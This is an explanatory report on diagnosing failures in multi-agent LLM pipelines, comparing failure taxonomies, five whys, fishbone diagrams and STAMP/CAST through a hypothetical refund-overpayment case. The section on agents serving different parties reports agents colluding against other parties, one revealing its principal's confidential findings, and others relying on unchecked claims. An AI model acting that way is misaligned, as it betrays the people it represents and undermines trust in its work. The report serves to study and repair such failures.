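The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 are percentage points, although people often quote them as percent. In relative terms, success rose by 37.5 and 62.5 percent.

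These gains come from few tasks. If the original system's true success rate were 25 percent, it would solve 11 or more of 32 tasks about 15 percent of the time by luck alone, and 13 or more about 4 percent of the time. The true rate is also uncertain, because the 25 percent comes from the same 32 tasks. The trial gives little support to rewriting the instructions and some to redesigning the workflow, although the redesigned system still failed on 19 tasks.

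### Failure modes in successful runs

Cemri and colleagues also found verification failures in runs that succeeded, much as Pitre and colleagues found errors in successful debates. An investigator therefore needs to know how often a label occurs in successful runs before using it to explain a failed one.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), by Sebin, Jha and colleagues, made that comparison for agents that investigate computer outages. The study applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark of IT tasks. An agent built with OpenAI's Codex had to diagnose faults in realistic environments, using one of three models. In the table below, recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found.

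| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The weaker models' failed runs contained more failure modes. Sebin and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which a small mismatch between reasoning and action early in the run leads the agent further and further from its task. The counts are consistent with a cascade but do not establish one, since a weaker model could also make several unrelated mistakes.

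Step repetition, the most common label in the MAST data, was present in over 90 percent of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent has to check the same measurement more than once to know whether a service has recovered. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs than in its successful ones, so it may sometimes have failed because it did not repeat steps enough.

Other modes were more closely associated with failure. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24 percent of traces, versus 7 percent for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. Sebin and colleagues classify this loss as a fatal mode, along with premature termination, unawareness of termination conditions, task derailment and failure to ask for clarification.

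The paper is inconsistent about incorrect verification. It describes this mode as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models and the most common fatal failure of Gemini-3-Flash, but also lists it among the modes from which an agent can recover. Incorrect verification may be common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones, which would explain part of the contradiction but would not justify calling it both fatal and recoverable.

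The traces came from one agent working with tools, so they provide little evidence about how work passes between agents. Sebin and colleagues also draw too strong a conclusion about repairs. They cite the MAST paper's 15.6-point gain as the most that changes such as prompt engineering can achieve. In the latest version of that paper, ChatDev's new workflow produced that gain, while the rewritten instructions produced a gain of 9.4 points.

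### Causes on low-code platforms

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* that step repetition, the most frequent failure mode in MAST, is only a surface symptom. A developer who learns that an agent repeated a step still does not know what to fix. Their taxonomy, revised in 2026, classifies failures by cause.

Ma, Wang and colleagues studied Dify and Coze, two platforms on which users build workflows with little or no programming by connecting boxes called nodes. A node may be an agent, a tool, a database search or a rule that determines where the work goes next. The researchers collected 307 failures from ten workflows, 293 from their own test runs and 14 reproduced from users' public reports. Three annotators located the decisive error in each failed run, then classified its cause.

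The causes fall into three levels. Agent-level causes include badly designed prompts, limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, and failed tool calls. Workflow-level causes include missing checks on inputs, faulty conditions, badly divided tasks and mismatched interfaces between agents. Platform-level causes are network problems and unavailable services. More than half of all failures started in agent and model nodes, and very few in ordinary code and template nodes.

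In 32 percent of the failures, the problem began at one node and became visible at another. In over 10 percent, the two nodes were more than 40 percent of the workflow's length apart. One travel assistant produced a plan that did not fit the available time. The user had to trace the plan back through seven connections between nodes to find that the planning agent had overlooked travel time because its prompt gave no constraints on how to divide the task. The label "disobey task specification" would describe the final plan correctly but would not identify the prompt as the cause.

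Ma, Wang and colleagues also inserted one cause of failure at a time into the workflows, leaving everything else unchanged. Defective prompts stopped the workflow in 5.3 percent of cases and produced poor results in 84.8 percent. Mismatched interfaces stopped it in 76.2 percent and produced poor results in 10.3 percent. The refund omission would probably belong with the prompt defects, which mostly produce poor results without stopping the workflow.

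Automated repairs worked in 16.3 percent of cases without information about the failure's location or cause, in 34.9 percent with part of that information, and in 66.8 percent with both. But language models were poor at finding the cause. Six models named it correctly in 8.3 to 13.0 percent of failures without the taxonomy, and in 24.1 to 33.6 percent when given its categories and definitions. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because choosing from a list is easier than producing the right category unaided.

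Other researchers have also tried to connect the symptoms of failures with their causes. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) records the fault, its symptom and its root cause separately, then searches for combinations that often occur together. It criticises MAST for not linking failures to causes in a system's implementation. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies a failure by the stage of the workflow and the capability involved, such as planning or memory.

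### Agents that serve different parties

MAST assumes that the agents are on the same side. The shop's four agents all work for the shop, but the customer could also send an agent, with its own instructions and documents that the shop could not see.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 multi-agent runs in 488 scenarios. Each agent acted for its own principal (a person or organisation) and ran in a separate container with private files and tools. The agents could find one another in a directory and exchange messages. Some scenarios were cooperative, such as assembling a legal memo from documents held by different agents. In others, such as contract negotiations, the parties had opposing interests. The agents used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

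The researchers again used grounded theory and arrived at 20 failure modes in four categories:

- **Discovery and delegation:** an agent does not contact the agent that has what it needs, or passes on a task with its limits changed.
- **Grounding and consistency:** the parties act on different or outdated pictures of the facts, or file records that disagree.
- **Verification:** an agent relies on an unchecked claim, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
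- **Conduct and fidelity:** an agent acts against its principal's interests or breaks the rules of the exchange.

They then compared each mode with its nearest equivalent in MAST.

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: the same failure occurs in both settings | 5 | An agent never checks another agent's claim |
| Sharper: the failure becomes more acute between separate parties | 6 | An agent never contacts another that holds material it needs |
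| Reframed: the MAST mode changes its meaning | 2 | An agent reveals its principal's private information |
| Native: MAST has no equivalent | 7 | Buyers' agents secretly agree not to bid against each other |

In the reframed modes, whether a behavior counts as a failure can depend on whom the agent serves. In MAST, information withholding is a failure because another agent on the same team needs the information. A buyer's agent, however, should withhold the buyer's maximum price from the seller, and would fail by revealing it. Three MAST modes have no counterpart in the new taxonomy: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. Shekkizhar and colleagues say these modes require a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

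Agents often failed to look for information that was available. In one legal scenario, the lead agent said it had not reviewed an expert report "because not provided". Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent. Whether a lead agent contacted other agents depended mainly on whether its instructions described what information they had.

No agent in any of the runs fetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but effective checks happened only when the procedure required them. In one scenario, an automatic comparison rejected a faulty file and the agents had to submit a corrected one. This is a reason for the refund shop to build the comparison with the policy into the workflow rather than rely on the checker to do it unprompted.

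Counting only failed outcomes can miss failures that happen during a run. In a dispute over a broken service agreement, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about the cause of one of the outages.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged failures automatically and had people check the most important tags, so they may have missed some failures. They also tested each model mainly with the software designed for it, which makes the effects of model and software hard to separate. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, but not how often each model produces them.

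### What a label can and cannot explain

When teams use the same labels for failures, each can find out how others repaired similar ones. A label also helps an investigator decide where to start. "Incomplete verification", for example, is a reason to read the checker's instructions. A team that labels every run consistently can measure whether a failure mode becomes rarer after a repair.

Counts of each kind of failure depend on which failures are recorded. In the GitHub reports that Li and colleagues collected, most of the evidence concerned the stage at which agents repeatedly carry out actions. They caution that this may partly reflect which failures people can observe and choose to report. Similarly, a shop that learns of failures from complaints may undercount overpayments, because customers who receive 100 euros too much have little reason to complain.

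One label can also cover several causes. The policy agent may have left out the 30-day limit because the orchestrator asked for a one-sentence summary, because the limit appeared only in a footnote, or because the model summarises badly. The label is information withholding in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. An incomplete check can come from a narrow instruction, a missing tool or a team in which each agent leaves the checking to another.

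Comparing failed and successful runs helps, but it can mislead in both directions. The shop's checker had the same narrow instruction for all 120 orders, so an annotator would find incomplete verification in all 36 failures and all 84 correct refunds. The label would not correlate with failure, even though a checker that compared each amount with the policy could have stopped every overpayment. The correct refunds did not need this check because their amounts were already right.

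The opposite mistake is to assume that a strong association is causal. If agents often repeated steps after a task had already gone wrong, failed runs would contain more step repetition than successful ones, but preventing the repetition would only make the agents fail sooner. *Repair or Resample?* therefore uses its categories to suggest where to intervene rather than to explain why a task failed. Testing such a suggestion still requires re-running the task with the suspected behaviour changed.

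Even a successful re-run would not explain the checker's narrow instruction or the 250-euro threshold. Both were set before the weekend's first order, so an annotator labeling the traces sees only their effects.

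## Five whys and fishbone diagrams

The shop could ask why the overpayments happened, then ask why about each answer, until it reaches a decision that someone made before the weekend. This is the idea behind five whys, a method from Toyota's factories. With a fishbone diagram, a team instead collects many possible causes before it follows any of them in depth.

### Ohno's stopped machine

Taiichi Ohno, a machine shop manager who helped create Toyota's production system, used five whys from the 1950s. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* reproduces his best-known example, about a machine that stopped:

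1. The machine stopped because an overload blew the fuse.
2. The overload occurred because the bearing had too little lubrication.
3. The bearing had too little lubrication because the pump was not delivering enough.
4. The pump was not delivering enough because its shaft was worn.
5. The shaft was worn because the pump had no strainer, and metal scrap got in.

Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and the new fuse would blow too.

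In a five whys analysis, a group writes down the problem, asks why it occurred, and then asks why about each answer until it reaches a cause whose removal would stop the problem from recurring. Five is only a guideline. Ohno sometimes needed three whys and sometimes eight, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute. His own five-whys example has seven, as Mark Graban points out in Lean Blog's *Even Ohno's Classic "5 Whys" Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), because the first and last answers each contain two steps.

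Graban mainly objects that the chain ends before explaining why the strainer was missing. In another version of the story, a worker had taken the part to repair a different machine, and the stockroom had none left because its reorder level was too low. Raising that level protects every machine that uses the part, not only the pump that gets a new strainer. Graban also quotes a question from an AI coaching tool: "Why was it possible for a machine to run without a strainer?" This moves the inquiry from how the fault arose to why nobody noticed it.

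A chain of whys can also go too far. Jeff Liker, who writes about Toyota, told Lean Blog that an investigator should look for a "controllable cause that will make an impact". The refund shop can't change the fact that language models sometimes drop details from summaries, but it can change what it asks for in a summary and what it does with the result.

The answers in a five whys analysis have to come from observation, which in an agent pipeline means reading the trace. Paradies (2007) reports in *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* that Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, thought the method often gave disappointing results because people deduced their answers instead of going to look.

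### Two chains for the refund weekend

The shop can start from at least two questions about the same 200-euro payment.

| Why | Why was the amount wrong? | Why did nobody stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment tool paid the 200 euros that the calculator agent had returned | The checker agent had passed the 200 euros |
| 2 | The calculator had applied a full refund | The arithmetic was correct for a full refund |
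| 3 | The policy summary promised customers a full refund | The checker had looked at nothing except the arithmetic |
| 4 | The policy agent had left the 30-day limit out of its summary | Its instructions told it to check only the arithmetic |
| Likely repair | Tell the policy agent to keep every time limit | Tell the checker to compare the amount with the policy |

Every answer in the table is true, yet the two chains end at different agents and lead to different repairs. In answering the first question, the analyst traces the data backward, while in answering the second, the analyst examines the safeguards. The wording of the question therefore strongly influences which root cause the analyst identifies.

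The root cause an analyst finds also depends on what the analyst knows. The first why in the right-hand column has a second true answer, that the payment tool requires human approval only above 250 euros. An accountant might have followed that answer and identified the threshold as the root cause, whereas an engineer who writes prompts all day is more likely to identify a prompt.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson gives several reasons why investigators stop where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, or the first one they can do something about. The information may run out, or the next answer may embarrass the organisation. The first refund chain stops because the trace does not show why the policy agent dropped the limit. The second could continue to the person who wrote the checker's instructions, but investigators may well stop before then if that person is present.

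Long-Term Care Survey Alert's *Tool* reprints a US Medicare agency form with a simple check for a proposed root cause: would the event have happened without that cause? Both refund causes appear to pass this check. If the summary had included the limit, the calculator would probably have returned 100 euros. If the checker had compared 200 euros with the full policy, it would probably have stopped the payment. The check can therefore rule out a false root cause, but it doesn't help choose between two conditions that were both needed for the failure.

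By definition, removing a root cause should also prevent similar failures. The checker's instructions meet this criterion better, because a checker that read the policy could also catch errors from a calculator that misread a complete summary. It would have to read the policy itself because 200 euros is consistent with the incomplete summary.

### The case against five whys

John Allspaw, who writes about software operations, argued for abandoning the five whys in his November 2014 essay *The infinite hows*. His first objection is that asking "why" easily turns into asking "who". In the textbook example he criticises, a server fails because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer misused it because he or she didn't know how to use it, and the chain of answers ends at a manager who trains new engineers poorly. The answers don't describe what the engineer did, what the tests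 showed, or why the approach seemed reasonable at the time.

Analysts can make the same mistake with agent pipelines. Concluding that "the policy agent was careless" leads to little more than an instruction to be careful. The judgement also depends on hindsight. "Customers receive a full refund" is an adequate summary for goods returned on day 12, and nobody would have called it an error if every customer that weekend had been on time. It would be more useful to establish what the orchestrator had asked for and whether the policy agent could know that the return was late.

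Allspaw would ask "how" instead of "why", and let the people involved describe what they saw, expected and were trying to achieve. This works only partly for agents, because an agent questioned afterwards generates a new explanation, which may not match what produced the original output. The trace can show what information the agent had, and the people who wrote its instructions can explain what they expected it to do.

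His second objection is that a chain allows only one cause per effect. In an earlier post on Kitchen Soap, he argued that failures in complex systems have several contributing causes, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", a formulation from the safety researcher Richard Cook and colleagues. The refunds fit this description, since either a better summary or a better checker alone would have prevented the harm.

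Critics in medicine make a similar point. Suppose a nurse gives a patient someone else's medication. One team asks why nobody checked the patient's wristband, learns that a printer jam had left the patient without one, and ends at the printer's design. Another asks why two patients with similar names were in the same room and ends at a staff shortage. Both chains may be correct, but each leaves the other team's causes unaddressed. The deepest cause is also not always the best one to fix. A scanner that keeps the medication locked until it has read the right wristband would prevent the mix-up whatever happened to the printer. Similarly, the refund shop could use an ordinary program to calculate the maximum allowed refund from the return date and block anything higher.

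Allspaw goes further and says there is no root cause to find, because investigators construct causes by deciding where to start and stop. The refund chains support his point about starting and stopping, but it doesn't follow that all causes are equally good. If the shop restores the 30-day limit and the overpayments disappear over enough re-runs, the limit made a difference, regardless of who chose to test it. His objection is stronger against the idea of a single root cause than against the idea of several.

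### Where the method is good enough

Defenders recommend five whys because it is quick and easy to learn. UBC d.studio's *Five Whys and Six Universal Questions* cautions that if the questions do not lead to an answer fairly quickly, the problem is more complex and may need another technique. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes the method as a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and unsuitable as a main technique for investigating patient safety incidents in complex systems. Even Allspaw conceded in his earlier post that five whys can get an organisation to start thinking critically about causes.

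Some agent failures are simple in this sense. For example, every refund might fail because the payment tool rejects the pipeline's expired password. The password expired because nobody renewed it, and nobody renewed it because the reminder went to an employee who had left. A fishbone diagram is unnecessary here because the failure occurs on every run, each "why" has one obvious answer, and an engineer can confirm the first answer in a minute by renewing the password.

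Microsoft's checkout example is a borderline case for five whys. The method would easily trace the rejected price to the pricing agent's new model. But the new model added the dollar sign only some of the time, and the chain of whys would not explain why some checkouts worked.

### When the same order can go either way

Some defenders of five whys say its purpose is to find what changed. Planet Lean describes it as a search for the condition that made a normally working part fail, or "what was different this time". That question works for Ohno's pump, which ran well until scrap got into it, but it may have no useful answer for an agent pipeline.

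Suppose the shop re-runs one of the 36 overpaid orders ten times with the same inputs, models and settings, and the customer gets the right amount seven times and too much three times. The models' randomness alone can cause an overpayment, so nothing else had to be different on the weekend. The only answer to "Why did this order fail?" is then the trivial one that it failed by chance, and the shop should ask why overpayments are this likely.

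The weekend's figures alone do not show this. A 30 percent failure rate could mean that every late return has a 30 percent chance of going wrong, or that 36 orders share some feature, such as a note from the customer, that makes the pipeline fail every time. In the second case, "what was different" is the right question. Re-running one overpaid order ten times would usually distinguish the two, because if each run had a 30 percent chance of overpaying, the probability of ten overpayments in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

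If the failures are a matter of chance, the shop can attach a frequency to each link. Suppose the traces show that the summary lacked the limit in 48 of the 120 orders, that the calculator returned the full price in 36 of those 48, and that the checker passed all 36. Suppose also that no order with a complete summary went wrong. Then

P(overpayment) = P(limit missing) × P(full price, given limit missing) × P(check passed, given full price)

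= 0.40 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.30

The payment tool does not change the result here, because every amount is below its threshold.

Reducing any one of these factors would lower the overpayment rate. If better instructions halved the number of incomplete summaries, the rate would fall to 0.20 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.15, or about 18 overpayments in 120 orders. If the checker caught nine out of ten wrong amounts, the rate would fall to 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.03, or about four overpayments. These forecasts assume that each repair doesn't change the other factors, and only re-runs can confirm them.

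The frequencies also show that the calculator got the amount right in 12 of the 48 orders with an incomplete summary, which a chain built from one failed order would miss. Perhaps it found the limit somewhere else in its input. If so, the easiest repair might be to make sure that it always receives that text. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) recommends giving investigators a side-by-side view of healthy and failing traces, and the shop should use one to compare these 12 orders with the other 36.

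### A branching version with evidence for each link

The criticisms suggest how to adapt five whys to agent pipelines. The analyst starts from a rate of failure and asks two questions, one about how the error arose and one about why nothing caught it. Any why may have several answers. For the refunds, with the frequencies supposed above, the result is a tree:

```
36 of 120 late returns overpaid
├─ Why did the wrong amount arise?
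│  ├─ The summary lacked the 30-day limit (48 of 120 orders)
│  │  ├─ ? The orchestrator did not mention the return date
│  │  └─ ? The policy gives the limit only in a footnote
│  └─ The calculator assumed a full refund (36 of those 48)
│     └─ ? It had no instruction to ask about conditions
└─ Why did nothing catch it?
   ├─ The checker tested only the arithmetic (all 120)
   │  └─ ? Its author expected another agent to check the rule
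   └─ The tool asks for approval only above 250 euros (all 120)
      └─ ? Nobody reviewed the threshold for refunds
```

Every line without a question mark needs a record to support it. The policy agent's input and output, read together, support the line about the missing limit, and the checker's standing instructions support the line about the narrow check. A line with a question mark is a guess until someone finds a record, asks the person who made the decision or runs a test. For the threshold, the shop has to ask whoever set it.

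A good way to find gaps in a branch is to read it from cause to effect, with "therefore" between the lines. "The summary lacked the limit, therefore the calculator returned the full price" has a gap, because in 12 orders the summary lacked the limit and the calculator did not return the full price. The missing limit made the error possible, but something else determined whether it happened.

The second question has the practical advantage of including the narrow check and the threshold from the start, although neither varied between good and bad runs.

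The tree takes more work than a plain chain. Someone has to read successful runs as well as failed ones, and the branches can multiply until nobody acts on any of them. Liker's advice to look for a controllable cause helps here, provided the team asks who controls a cause before dismissing it. The finance manager may be able to change the 250-euro threshold quite easily, even if the engineers can't.

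### Ishikawa's fishbone diagram

Kaoru Ishikawa of Tokyo University developed the cause-and-effect diagram in 1943, according to Reshef's *Fishbone Diagram*. The effect is in a box at the right, like a fish's head, and a horizontal line, the spine, leads to it. Main categories of cause branch off the spine, and more specific causes branch off the categories.

*Fishbone*, a guide from the quality-management society ASQ, describes the usual procedure. A group of people who know the process first agrees on a statement of the problem and chooses categories of causes. Ishikawa's standard categories were the "6 Ms": materials, machinery, methods, measurement, manpower and Mother Nature (the environment). He encouraged people to rename them to suit their work. The group asks why the problem happens, writes each idea on a branch, and asks why again to add smaller branches. When ideas run out, the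 group turns to the branches with the fewest entries. Finally, it decides which causes to investigate.

A cause can go on more than one branch. In ASQ's example of a product contaminated with iron, "calibration" appears under both methods and measurement. Such overlaps are harmless while a group is collecting ideas, but they mean that the number of entries on a branch can't be used to measure the branch's importance.

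A fishbone diagram gives a group more structure than five whys, according to the US Medicare agency's guide. NHS England and NHS Improvement suggest using the diagram first to collect possible causes, then five whys to explore some of them further.

### Categories of cause for AI agents

The 6 Ms fit a factory better than a group of language models. Ezell and colleagues offer more suitable categories, adapted from methods for studying human error: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

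System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding code. In May 2025, for instance, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Contextual factors are specific to the task or environment. They include unclear or conflicting instructions, tools that are unavailable or have excessive permissions, and information that is missing, outdated or malicious. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders. The same agent gives generic advice when it has used up its allowance of database requests.

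Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task, and Ezell and colleagues sort them by function:

- **Observation:** the agent misses relevant information or attends to the wrong information.
- **Understanding:** it misinterprets information or draws a conclusion from too little of it.
- **Decision-making:** it chooses a poor goal or course of action.
- **Action execution:** it carries out the chosen action incorrectly or fails to act.

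Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. The assistant makes an observation error if it overlooks an existing part of the code, and a decision-making error if it builds a custom form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. The terms describe observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think as people do.

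This framework barely covers what happens between agents, so a pipeline needs a fourth branch for handoffs. Some evidence suggests that many failures would belong there. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that workflow problems were the most frequent cause across several kinds of issue. Most of the failures it examined came from systems that mishandled the state of the workflow or kept using outdated context. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes "insufficient context" among its failure modes, meaning that a model's input lacks essential information. For the calculator, the refund failure was a case of insufficient context.

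### A fishbone for the refunds

With these four branches, the shop's diagram has the following outline:

```
 System factors      Contextual factors
       \                    \
        \                    \
─────────┴──────────┬─────────┴──────────┬────▶ 36 of 120 late
                   /                    /       returns overpaid
                  /                    /
        Cognitive errors           Handoffs
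```

The table fills in the smaller bones and adds a column that ordinary fishbone diagrams lack, for what the shop knows about each entry.

| Branch | Type | Possible cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training | A model update changed how the policy agent summarises | Compare model versions before and during the weekend |
| | System prompt | The checker's instructions cover only the arithmetic | Known |
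| | Scaffolding | The software cut the limit from the policy text | Ruled out: the policy agent's input contains the limit |
| Contextual factors | Task definition | The orchestrator asked for "the rule" without mentioning a late return | Read the orchestrator's message |
| | Tools | The payment tool asks for approval only above 250 euros | Known |
| | Information | The policy gives the limit only in a footnote | Read the policy |
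| Cognitive errors | Observation | The policy agent overlooked the limit | Omission known, reason unknown |
| | Understanding | The calculator took "full refund" to include late returns | Read its input and output |
| | Decision-making | The calculator did not ask whether any conditions applied | Read its messages |
| Handoffs | Content | The calculator worked from a summary that lacked the limit | Known |
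| | Content | The checker received the amount but not the policy | Read the checker's input |
| | Responsibility | No agent had the job of comparing the amount with the policy | Known |

The "action execution" type has no entry because the payment tool paid exactly the amount passed to it. Some of the other entries could go in a different category. The 250-euro threshold is contextual because it is a property of a tool, but it is also a system factor because the shop chose it when designing the pipeline. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

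The diagram adds several leads that neither of the two short chains produced, including the model update and the footnote. It also gives handoffs their own branch. An analyst who reads the policy agent's step and the checker's step separately can easily miss that no agent was assigned to compare the amount with the policy.

Most of the entries are still untested ideas. To narrow them down, the Minnesota Department of Health recommends looking for causes that appear repeatedly, counting how often each one occurs, and plotting causes against effects. Counting is useful for agents because a program can search all 120 traces for the missing limit. Repetition on the diagram is much weaker evidence. The missing limit appears on two branches of the refund diagram only because one agent's omission is also a gap in the next agent's input.

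### Order, feedback and interaction

A fishbone diagram does not show the order of events. The table lists the overlooked limit and the narrow check as equal entries, although the first came two steps before the second. The diagram also does not show how one category leads to another. In Ezell and colleagues' framework, system and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which are closest to the incident. When all three are drawn as branches of the same spine, a reader cannot see that the footnote may have caused the oversight.

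Every bone points towards the head, so the diagram can't show feedback either. Nothing in the shop's pipeline sends a doubtful amount back to the policy agent, and no report of Saturday's overpayments reached anyone who could have stopped Sunday's. STAMP and CAST focus mainly on this kind of missing feedback, and describe a system by who controls whom and what information comes back.

The diagram also does not show how causes combine. The overpayments on the refund weekend required both an incomplete summary and a check that ignored the policy, but the same two bones could describe causes that are each enough to produce an overpayment alone. The shop has to fix both causes if each is enough alone, but only one if an overpayment requires both. A team can write "and" or "or" next to the bones, but that turns the diagram into a causal tree, so the team might as well use a causal tree from the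 start.

A fishbone diagram is most useful early in an investigation, when the main danger is that the team settles on its first idea. It works as a list of possible causes to check in the trace. It is a poor final report because it doesn't show which of those causes anyone has confirmed.

### Five whys as a reviewer's questions

There appears to be no controlled test of five whys or fishbone diagrams on the failures of agent pipelines. Ochi and Uchiyama (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Five Whys as an Epistemic-Honesty Scaffold for Multi-Agent LLM Analysis*. They added five whys to a multi-agent system that looked for causes in factory data, not for the causes of its own failures.

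In each round, one agent proposes an analysis, another runs it, and a third adds the results to a graph of claims that support or contradict one another. A fourth agent writes the final report. Ochi and Uchiyama added a reviewer, also a language model, which receives only the system's main conclusion and the chain of questions and answers so far, not the data. Once per round, it asks what mechanism makes a claim true and where in the data the evidence for it is.

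They ran the system with and without the reviewer, from the same starting point and for the same number of rounds, up to eight. One data set, from a collaboration with Toyota, recorded the power consumption of a coating process over several years. The real causes of that consumption, such as production schedules, weather and operator activity, were not in the data, so the right answer was that the data could not show the cause. The other data set was a public series of monthly airline passenger numbers, in which growth and the seasons explain most of the pattern.

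In the featured run on the factory data, the system with the reviewer proposed three explanations for a fall in power use: the outside temperature, a sudden change on a particular date, and a switch between operating modes. It tested each one after a question from the reviewer, then withdrew it. Its final report attributed the fall to causes outside the data. Without the reviewer, the system recommended a scheduling change based on the third explanation, though it stated that it could not verify the effect.

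To measure this over more runs, Ochi and Uchiyama counted contested claims. Each claim *a* has a grounding score *g*(*a*) between 0 and 1 for its direct evidence. Its validity is

*v*(*a*) = *g*(*a*) / (1 + Σ *v*(*b*))

where the sum covers all claims *b* that attack it. A claim is contested when its validity is lower than its grounding. For example, a claim with a grounding of 1 and one attacker with a validity of 1 has a validity of 0.5. On the factory data, more contested claims should mean that the system is leaving rival explanations open instead of settling on one without proof.

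The table gives the mean number of contested claims over three runs, with the count for each run in brackets. The analyst is the model that the analysing agents use.

| Data | Analyst | Reviewer | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.3 (9, 4, 3) | 9.7 (13, 2, 14) |
| Factory | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 (17, 15, 13) | 19.7 (23, 25, 11) |
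| Factory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.3 (18, 11, 2) | 13.0 (34, 5, 0) |
| Factory | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (7, 2, 12) | 3.7 (0, 0, 11) |

Ochi and Uchiyama interpret the first three rows as an increase in honest disagreement when the data does not contain the cause, and the last row as convergence when it does. They acknowledge that individual runs vary widely and sometimes show the opposite. In the first three rows, the count rose in five pairs of runs and fell in four.

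The number of contested claims also varied widely between sets of runs without a reviewer. On the factory data, Haiku averaged 5.3 contested claims in one set and 10.3 in another, and Opus averaged 15.0 and 9.3. These gaps of 5.0 and 5.7 must come from chance or from differences in the number of rounds. The rises that Ochi and Uchiyama attribute to the reviewer are smaller, between 2.7 and 4.7, so the counts are weak evidence that the reviewer had any effect.

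The featured run is more persuasive because the system carried out tests that it had not run without the reviewer. But the reviewer's instructions allowed for this outcome. The reviewer had been told that the cause of a series often lies outside the data, and that it should declare the search over once the alternatives have failed. One of its questions was whether the system must "concede" that the data contained no scheduling feature to explain the decline, which is a fairly strong hint. Ochi and Uchiyama did not compare five whys with a plain request for evidence, so the benefit may come simply from asking for evidence. They also can't rule out that the reviewer sometimes makes the system withdraw a correct claim.

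When Opus was both analyst and reviewer, it concluded even without the reviewer's questions that the causes could not be proved. Ochi and Uchiyama infer that the method helps models that are good enough to act on a question but not to ask it themselves. The evidence is thin, since they also report that the benefit did not consistently peak at intermediate capability across their three runs.

The refund shop could still use the reviewer's question with little effort, whether a person or a language model does the analysis. The trace contains the policy agent's input and output, so the question can be answered for the claim that the agent left out the limit, but not yet for the claim that it did so because the limit was in a footnote.

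## STAMP and CAST applied to agent pipelines

A single chain of whys easily overlooks gaps such as the shop's missing policy check and overpayment report, because a check that nobody made is not an event. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed an accident model that starts from such gaps, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because a system's controls did not keep its behaviour within safe limits.

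### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson uses the term safety constraint for a limit that a system must stay within, such as the maximum pressure allowed in a chemical reactor. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces the constraint by giving commands (control actions) to the process below it. The controller then receives feedback from the process about what happened.

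The controller decides what to do based on its process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process. Accidents often follow when that picture is wrong, usually because feedback is missing, late or incorrect. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a controller that registers catalyst as added to a reactor when nobody has added it.

Controllers form a hierarchy. A regulator sets rules for a company, its managers set procedures for the operators, and the operators run the plant. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include written policies and shared habits as well as devices such as valves.

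This kind of accident can happen without anything breaking. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the designers of the control software had deliberately included features that made the reaction harder for the operators to control. The software worked as designed, and so did the refund checker when it approved 200 euros.

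Leveson distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The first two examples below happened on the refund weekend, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Unsafe control action | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give an action that is needed | The checker does not stop a 200-euro refund for a late return |
| The controller gives an action that creates a danger | The orchestrator orders a payment of 200 euros when the shop owes 100 |
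| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The orchestrator orders the payment before the checker has answered |
| The controller keeps up a continuous action for too long or too short a time | The shop suspends automatic refunds but resumes them before anyone has repaired the pipeline |

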